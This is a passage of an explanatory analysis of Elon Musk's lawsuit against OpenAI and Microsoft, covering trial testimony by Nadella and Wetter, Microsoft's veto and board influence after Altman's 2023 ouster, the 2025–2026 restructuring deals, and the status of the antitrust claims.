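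Nadella argued that it had done the reverse by creating one of the world's largest nonprofits. By the time he testified, the nonprofit's 26 percent stake in the business was worth nearly $200 billion, according to testimony from OpenAI's side. But he admitted that he knew of no full-time staff at the nonprofit before March 2026, knew of nothing it had produced, and had little idea what it was meant to be working on.

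His claim and his admissions are consistent, because a nonprofit can have enormous assets and do almost nothing. But a large endowment is only a partial answer to a charitable trust claim. Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, told reporters that the nonprofit Musk funded was supposed to develop safe AI itself. Nadella replied that the nonprofit had approved the for-profit subsidiary to keep pursuing its mission.

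### What Wetter's figures counted

Michael Wetter told the jury that Microsoft had earned about $9.5 billion in direct revenue from the partnership through March 2025, and that its total spending would be "upwards of $100 billion" by the end of June 2026. These totals seem to show Microsoft losing heavily.

Subtracting the revenue total from the spending total would be misleading, partly because the spending total covers 15 more months, a period of rapid growth. It also includes the $13 billion of investment commitments, the cost of hosting OpenAI's work, and Azure infrastructure that Microsoft keeps. Another problem is that the revenue total is narrow. GeekWire cited a report by The Information that put Microsoft's OpenAI-related revenue above $30 billion between 2023 and 2025, counting server rentals, revenue-sharing payments and sales of Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant.

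Microsoft's annual report gives a more recent figure of $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI for the year to June 2026 alone. These figures are all revenue, not profit. Still, Wetter's $100 billion figure is strong evidence of substantial assistance, regardless of what it was meant to show about risk.

### Whether the veto amounted to control

Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft had both paid for and controlled OpenAI's transformation. They cited Microsoft's approval rights, which were described in an internal OpenAI memo from June 2019. "Major Decisions" of the subsidiary needed the consent of its limited partners, the investors who did not run the business. These included changes to its structure, payments to partners, and any merger or dissolution.

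Each investor's vote was proportional to the capital it had contributed, and a decision needed a majority. Microsoft's first $1 billion gave it 85 percent of the votes, so no major decision could pass without its support. Wetter acknowledged that Microsoft's share of the capital later reached 98 percent. Its claim on future profits was much smaller than its voting power. By Schizer's figures, Microsoft's caps made up a third of what OpenAI owed its investors.

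Wetter answered that Microsoft had never refused a request for approval. He also testified that it had no seat on OpenAI's board and "zero voting rights".

A veto can influence a company even if it is never used. OpenAI's leaders knew they needed Microsoft's consent, so they had little reason to propose anything it would reject. A perfect record of approvals could mean that Microsoft took no interest, or that OpenAI settled every difference before asking. To show which was true, Musk needed an example of a plan that OpenAI had dropped or changed to get Microsoft's approval, and the trial coverage describes none.

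The veto also let Microsoft block major decisions but not make them. Microsoft could not direct OpenAI's research or choose its chief executive, and OpenAI's directors removed Altman in November 2023 without consulting it. Microsoft does not treat OpenAI as part of its own business in its accounts, which is consistent with this limited control. Accounting rules for certain investments require that treatment when a company directs the activities that matter most to the other business's results and bears a significant share of the gains or losses. Microsoft made this judgment itself, and no court has tested it.

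The approval rights alone therefore seem too limited to call "control". But Musk did not have to prove control to win on aiding and abetting. He objected mainly to OpenAI's change of structure, a kind of decision Microsoft could veto. Wetter confirmed in his deposition that Microsoft's rights covered the 2025 conversion of the for-profit business. He also testified that Microsoft had never refused a request, which meant it had consented every time OpenAI asked.

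### The new terms of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that it would abandon the capped-profit structure. It signed a nonbinding memorandum with Microsoft in September 2025 and a final agreement that October. The for-profit business became a public benefit corporation, which commits to a stated public purpose while earning profits for shareholders. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved the change. Bret Taylor, the nonprofit's chairman, testified that its board still controlled the new company.

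Microsoft exchanged its capped rights for about 27 percent of the shares, with no limit on their value. A Microsoft post republished by invest24 valued the stake at about $135 billion, and Nadella said on an earnings call that Microsoft had "roughly 10Xed" its money. OpenAI also agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

By May 2026 OpenAI was valued at $852 billion. At that valuation, a 27 percent stake would be worth about $230 billion, two and a half times the old $92 billion limit. The nonprofit had given up its right to everything left after the capped investors were paid. That right is hard to value because investors set the $852 billion price after the caps had gone. Nadella suggested that Microsoft had made a sacrifice too, since it could have expected a larger stake if OpenAI had become an ordinary company.

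Microsoft and OpenAI changed their terms again on 27 April 2026, the day jury selection began. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI could now sell its products through any cloud provider, although they would normally appear first on Azure. Microsoft kept its license to OpenAI's technology through 2032, but the license is no longer exclusive. Microsoft also stopped paying OpenAI a share of its revenue, while OpenAI would keep paying Microsoft through 2030, up to a cap that The Information reported as $38 billion. OpenAI's payments no longer depend on whether it achieves AGI.

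OpenAI was already moving away from Microsoft. In February it had made Amazon the exclusive outside cloud distributor of Frontier, its platform for AI agents, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but took no legal action, according to the research firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). This suggests that Microsoft did not control OpenAI by early 2026, but it is poor evidence about the years before the restructuring, when Microsoft held nearly all the votes among investors.

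Microsoft's stake had fallen to about 25 percent by the end of June. Its revenue from OpenAI has kept rising, as Hood predicted in 2019. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reported that this revenue reached $10 billion in the quarter to September, about 11 percent of Microsoft's total revenue.

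## Altman's removal, OpenAI's board and the antitrust claims

Microsoft's approval rights did not let it choose OpenAI's chief executive or directors. Musk's lawyers argued that Microsoft influenced those choices anyway, relying mainly on messages from November 2023, when OpenAI's board fired Altman and rehired him within days. Microsoft's links to the board also feature in Musk's antitrust claims, which no jury has heard.

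### Five days in November 2023

The directors fired Altman on 17 November, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". Microsoft had a few minutes' warning, according to GeekWire. Nadella testified that he had not known of the plan and was "pretty surprised, to say the least". He thought a director should have contacted him first, since Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor. He questioned board members afterwards but never got a specific explanation, and he suspected "jealousies". He told the jury that the whole affair was "amateur city, as far as I was concerned", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI 'amateur city' in Musk-Altman feud*.

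Brockman left with Altman, and Nadella feared that many of OpenAI's staff would follow. He offered both men jobs at Microsoft. He testified that he wanted to keep them from starting a new AI company or joining Google or Musk's xAI, while he assured customers that their services would continue. "We wanted to hang on to the band," he said. Microsoft prepared a subsidiary in a day and estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost $25 billion, almost twice what it had committed to invest in OpenAI.

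Microsoft had good reason to protect itself, because its products depended on OpenAI's models. But the job offer also weakened the directors' position, whether or not Nadella meant it to. OpenAI's staff could now move to a rich employer that already had the computing power they needed. If the directors held out, they risked having nobody left to run the company.

Molo asked Nadella about a podcast interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, in which Nadella had said of OpenAI that "we are below them, above them and around them". Nadella answered that he had meant the technology. He said Microsoft had "agency" and would have kept its stake in the technology even if OpenAI had collapsed.

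That is a believable thing for a chief executive to tell worried customers. It also helps explain Microsoft's bargaining power, since an investor that can carry on without a company has less need to accept the decisions of that company's board. Axios' *Microsoft gives up observer seat on OpenAI board* (2024) reported that Microsoft played "a key behind-the-scenes role" in Altman's return and the changes to OpenAI's governance that followed.

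### The messages about new directors

By 21 November Altman was negotiating his return. He discussed candidates for a new board in a text thread with Nadella, Scott and Brad Smith, Microsoft's president. The court had released the thread with the candidates' names blacked out, but many became public when Nadella testified.

Scott's "strong, strong no" was about Diane Greene, a former chief executive of Google Cloud, GeekWire reported. Scott had suggested Bing Gordon, a video game executive and venture capitalist, until Nadella mentioned Gordon's connections to Amazon, where he had been a director for 14 years. Nadella acknowledged on the stand that he had objected to both because of their ties to Microsoft's AI competitors.

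Nadella, Smith and Scott also put forward at least 11 outsiders for the board. Nadella suggested Sue Desmond-Hellmann, who had run the Gates Foundation, and Ursula Burns, who had run Xerox. Smith proposed two people with Netflix connections, describing one as "solid, thoughtful, calm". Scott listed half a dozen more, then offered to leave Microsoft for six months and do the job himself, adding that he was "not really serious". Nadella reacted to that message with a thumbs down. Desmond-Hellmann joined the board in March 2024 and is the only one of these candidates now on it.

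That evening Altman proposed a board of three: Bret Taylor, former US Treasury secretary Larry Summers, and Adam D'Angelo, who had been on the board that fired him. Smith thought Summers was smart "but so mercurial" and too risky. Altman replied that he would accept the arrangement to save the company and asked, "can you guys live with it?" Nadella asked whether he could call Summers that night. Summers joined the board and stayed until November 2025.

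Nadella defended his suggestions for OpenAI's board by saying that Altman and other OpenAI insiders had asked for his views and that the board could have ignored them. Musk's lawyer asked why none of the people he suggested had a background in AI safety. Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board with "the right sort of maturity" to keep OpenAI from collapsing.

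Part of the thread fits the description of advice, which a board can ignore without consequences. Altman sought the executives' opinions, but most of their suggestions were not adopted, and Summers was appointed despite Smith's doubts. However, Altman's question about whether Microsoft could "live with" the new board sounds like a request for consent. He could hardly disregard Nadella's opinion of the directors, because he was trying to return to a company that depended on Microsoft's money and computing power.

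At least some of what Microsoft did is therefore better described as pressure than as advice. Neither Greene nor Gordon joined the board, but the published messages do not prove that Microsoft's objections were the reason. Altman was not a director at the time and could not appoint anyone himself, so Microsoft could influence the outcome only through his negotiations or its own contacts with the board.

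The evidence does not show that Microsoft controlled OpenAI's board. Microsoft had to bargain for what it got. If it had controlled the board, it would have learned of Altman's dismissal before it was decided and could have kept Summers from becoming a director.

Nadella's reason for the objections may help Musk more than the effect they had. Directors of a charity are supposed to serve its purpose, and Nadella was ruling people out because they had links to Microsoft's competitors. Google competes with OpenAI too, so a director loyal to Google might also have been a poor choice for OpenAI, but Nadella didn't give that reason. However, the exchange took place ten months after the $10 billion investment, so it is weak evidence of what Microsoft knew when it made that deal.

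### Hoffman and Templeton

Nadella has said publicly that Microsoft did not want a seat on OpenAI's board. Axios reported that after Altman's removal Microsoft pushed for an observer seat, whose holder attends board meetings but has no vote. Microsoft gave the role to Deannah "Dee" Templeton, its vice president for partnerships and operations in technology and research, who held it from November 2023 to July 2024.

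Templeton could not vote, which is consistent with Michael Wetter's testimony that Microsoft had "zero voting rights" on the board. But an observer can still learn a company's plans, and antitrust concerns include competitors sharing such information as well as how they vote.

Microsoft gave up the seat in a letter of 9 July 2024, saying that OpenAI had made "significant progress" and that the role was no longer needed. Musk alleged that the real reason was an investigation by antitrust regulators. ABC News' *Microsoft quits OpenAI board seat as antitrust scrutiny of artificial intelligence pacts* also placed the decision in the context of growing official interest in AI partnerships, though the timing alone cannot establish Microsoft's motive.

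Reid Hoffman had a stronger position because he was a full director of both companies. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017 and served on OpenAI's until March 2023. Gonzalez Rogers dated Hoffman's arrival on OpenAI's board to March 2018, while federal agencies summarizing Musk's complaint put it a year earlier. The later date fits better with Scott's testimony that he heard in 2018 that Hoffman was joining. Either way, Hoffman was on both boards when Microsoft invested in OpenAI in 2019, 2021 and January 2023.

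The trial coverage mentions no testimony from Hoffman or Templeton, and it is unclear whether lawyers deposed either of them. If neither testified, the jury did not hear directly from them what they learned through OpenAI's board or what, if anything, they passed on to Microsoft.

It is also unclear whether and when each of them stopped being a defendant. Musk sued them only over the overlapping board roles, under federal antitrust law and California's unfair competition law. After the judge dismissed the federal claim in March 2025, they asked her to remove them from the case, according to MLex's *Microsoft defendants advocate in US for dismissal from Musk's OpenAI lawsuit* (2025). MLex reported in *Musk calls dismissal of Microsoft defendants from OpenAI litigation 'unwarranted'* (2025) that Musk objected.

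On 1 May, Gonzalez Rogers ruled only on the claims she had chosen for phase one (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, 2025), leaving the state claim against the two defendants undecided. Musk's *Second Amended Complaint* (2025), filed three weeks later, still named both. It also repeated the federal claim, but repeating a dismissed claim does not revive it.

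### What Musk and xAI alleged

In November 2024, the *Verified First Amended Complaint* (2024) added the antitrust claims, which are the main federal claims. It accused Microsoft and OpenAI of using their partnership to shut out competitors such as xAI.

| Law | What it restricts | Allegation | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sherman Act, Section 1 | Agreements that unreasonably restrain trade | Investors had to promise not to fund OpenAI's rivals | Injunction refused, claim undecided |
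| Sherman Act, Section 2 | Gaining or keeping a monopoly by unfair means | Microsoft and OpenAI have a monopoly, "or near so", in generative AI | Undecided |
| Clayton Act, Section 7 | Acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition | The partnership is a "de facto merger" | Undecided |
| Clayton Act, Section 8 | Interlocking directorates | Hoffman and Templeton linked the two boards | Dismissed in March 2025 |

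Musk and xAI also brought a claim under the Clayton Act's rules on exclusive dealing and several claims under California law.

An interlocking directorate exists when the same person, or representatives of the same company, serve on the boards of two competitors. Section 8 prohibits most of them without requiring proof of harm, because shared directors give competitors an easy way to coordinate their decisions or exchange sensitive information. Musk alleged that Microsoft and OpenAI had coordinated decisions and exchanged sensitive information.

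The law exempts companies that compete only slightly, including when the competing sales are less than 2 percent of either company's total sales. For Microsoft, 2 percent is several billion dollars a year. The exemption could have mattered for most of Hoffman's time on both boards, when the market for generative AI was small, but the case never got far enough for the judge to consider it.

The allegations are also in tension, because evidence of Microsoft's control over OpenAI could strengthen one claim while weakening another. The complaint states that "Microsoft is now OpenAI, and OpenAI, Microsoft", which fits a claim about a merger. But Section 8 applies only to competitors, and Section 1 requires an agreement between separate businesses, since a company cannot conspire with itself. Plaintiffs may argue alternative theories, so this inconsistency did not by itself defeat the claims.

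### The agencies' support for Musk

Musk and xAI asked for a preliminary injunction to stop the alleged conduct until trial. OpenAI replied that the complaint about directors was moot because Hoffman and Templeton had both left.

The US Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission, in their *Statement of Interest of the United States and Federal Trade Commission* (2025), disagreed on the law. They argued that a resignation does not by itself end a Section 8 claim, because the company might do the same thing again and might still hold sensitive information the director had obtained. They relied on *TRW v. FTC*, a Ninth Circuit decision that let a case continue even though the director had resigned and promised to avoid illegal directorships in future. They also argued that a company cannot escape the law by giving its representative a different title. The Star's *US supports Musk argument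 in OpenAI lawsuit* (2025) reported their view that observers are not exempt.

The agencies took no position on whether Musk's allegations were true or whether he should get his injunction. Two FTC commissioners supported the filing but disliked part of its reasoning. Ferguson (2025), in *Concurring Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, wrote that he would have left out an argument based on the FTC's own statute. The law firm BCLP pointed out that the agencies had previously let companies settle such cases through a resignation, and that they had cited no case for their conclusion that leftover information could allow a claim to continue.

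### Why the judge refused an injunction

Gonzalez Rogers rejected the request on 4 March 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). She avoided the agencies' argument on the interlocking directorate by treating the issue as one of standing, which requires a live dispute when the claim is brought, rather than mootness, which arises when a live dispute ends after someone sues. She wrote that there "was no claim to moot", since Templeton had left OpenAI's board four months before Musk added the claim and Hoffman had left 20 months before.

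Musk argued that the overlap might resume, and submitted interviews in which Hoffman seemed unhappy about having left. The judge did not think the interviews showed that he was likely to return. She also found no concrete evidence that regulators' suspicions had prompted the resignations. She dismissed the Section 8 claim without deciding whether an observer counts as a director or whether Microsoft and OpenAI were competitors.

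Gonzalez Rogers's treatment of *TRW* may be the most disputable part of the ruling. The Ninth Circuit allowed that case even though the FTC had brought it after the director resigned. She concluded that later Supreme Court decisions on standing prevented her from doing the same for Musk.

The claim about investors failed for lack of evidence. The judge held that Musk personally had no standing to bring it, which left xAI to pursue it. The company relied mainly on three news articles reporting that OpenAI had asked its investors not to fund competitors. These were hearsay, and she gave them little weight. xAI admitted that it could not produce a sworn statement from any investor confirming its theory.

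Altman denied the allegation in a sworn declaration. He said OpenAI had let investors back its competitors, but that those with continuing access to its confidential information would lose that access if they made "non-passive" investments in a rival. The judge thought there could be legitimate reasons for such a rule. An investor closely involved with two competitors might carry secrets from one to the other. Musk saw the same danger in Hoffman and Templeton.

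The evidence that Microsoft took part in the alleged boycott was weaker still. For the court to presume the boycott illegal, xAI needed evidence of an agreement between businesses at the same level of the market, either between OpenAI and Microsoft to organize the boycott or among the investors to join it. xAI showed neither, and the articles mentioned Microsoft only in passing as an investor in OpenAI. The judge wrote that a close business relationship was not enough to make one company responsible for the other's behavior.

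xAI also had trouble proving that it needed urgent help, since it had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's own investors. It argued that an early lead is especially valuable in AI and cited Nadella's statement that OpenAI had enjoyed a "two-year lead". The judge did not think one remark could support such a broad claim.

The judge refused an injunction on the claim about investors, finding that xAI had not shown it was likely to win, but she did not decide the claim itself or what OpenAI had told investors. With the remaining antitrust claims on hold, she did not expect the full case to be ready until 2027 or 2028.

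### How the trial affected the antitrust claims

Some of the testimony the jurors heard could come up again in phase two. Nadella's objections to Greene and Gordon are useful to Musk because they show Microsoft using its access to Altman to keep people with ties to its competitors off OpenAI's board. Nadella's admission that he wanted to keep Altman and Brockman away from Google and xAI is also useful to Musk, but trying to hire people before a rival does is common and normally lawful.

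The same testimony also helps Microsoft by suggesting that it faced serious competitors. Microsoft invested in 2019 partly to catch up with Google. In 2023, Nadella believed that Altman could quickly find work at Google or xAI, or start his own company. OpenAI's more recent deal with Amazon makes it harder to argue that Microsoft has closed off access to OpenAI's technology.

After the verdict, Gonzalez Rogers said one lesson of the trial was that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry". Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about US antitrust claims*, thought the testimony would not make Musk's remaining claims easier to prove.

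Competition in 2026 does not fully rebut Musk's antitrust claims, however. He could argue that Microsoft and OpenAI had more power in earlier years, especially just after ChatGPT appeared, or that they dominate some narrower market than AI as a whole. Google's lead in research in 2019 is weak evidence of who was selling chatbots in 2023. Musk would still need better evidence than he had in March 2025, particularly of an agreement between Microsoft and OpenAI to harm their rivals.

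### The claims since the verdict

On 1 July 2026 Gonzalez Rogers appointed R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the antitrust claims and everything else that had not reached final judgment, according to MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026). A mediator helps the parties negotiate but cannot impose a settlement.

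Musk then won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported on 10 July in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*. They doubted that the claims would succeed, given the judge's skepticism and Microsoft's defense at trial. They also noted that Musk seemed to be the only private litigant challenging the large technology companies' AI alliances so broadly.

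Two related lawsuits have progressed since then. In one, ChatGPT users allege that Microsoft undermined OpenAI by forcing it to use only Microsoft's cloud. A federal judge in California dismissed their antitrust claim but refused to send the rest of the case to private arbitration, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed*. In the other, in Texas, Musk's company SpaceXAI settled with Apple over the use of ChatGPT in Apple's devices but is still suing OpenAI, according to Law360's *OpenAI Can't See SpaceXAI, Apple Antitrust Settlement Terms*. Neither case decides Musk's claims against Microsoft, and no settlement or trial date for those claims had been reported by early December 2026.
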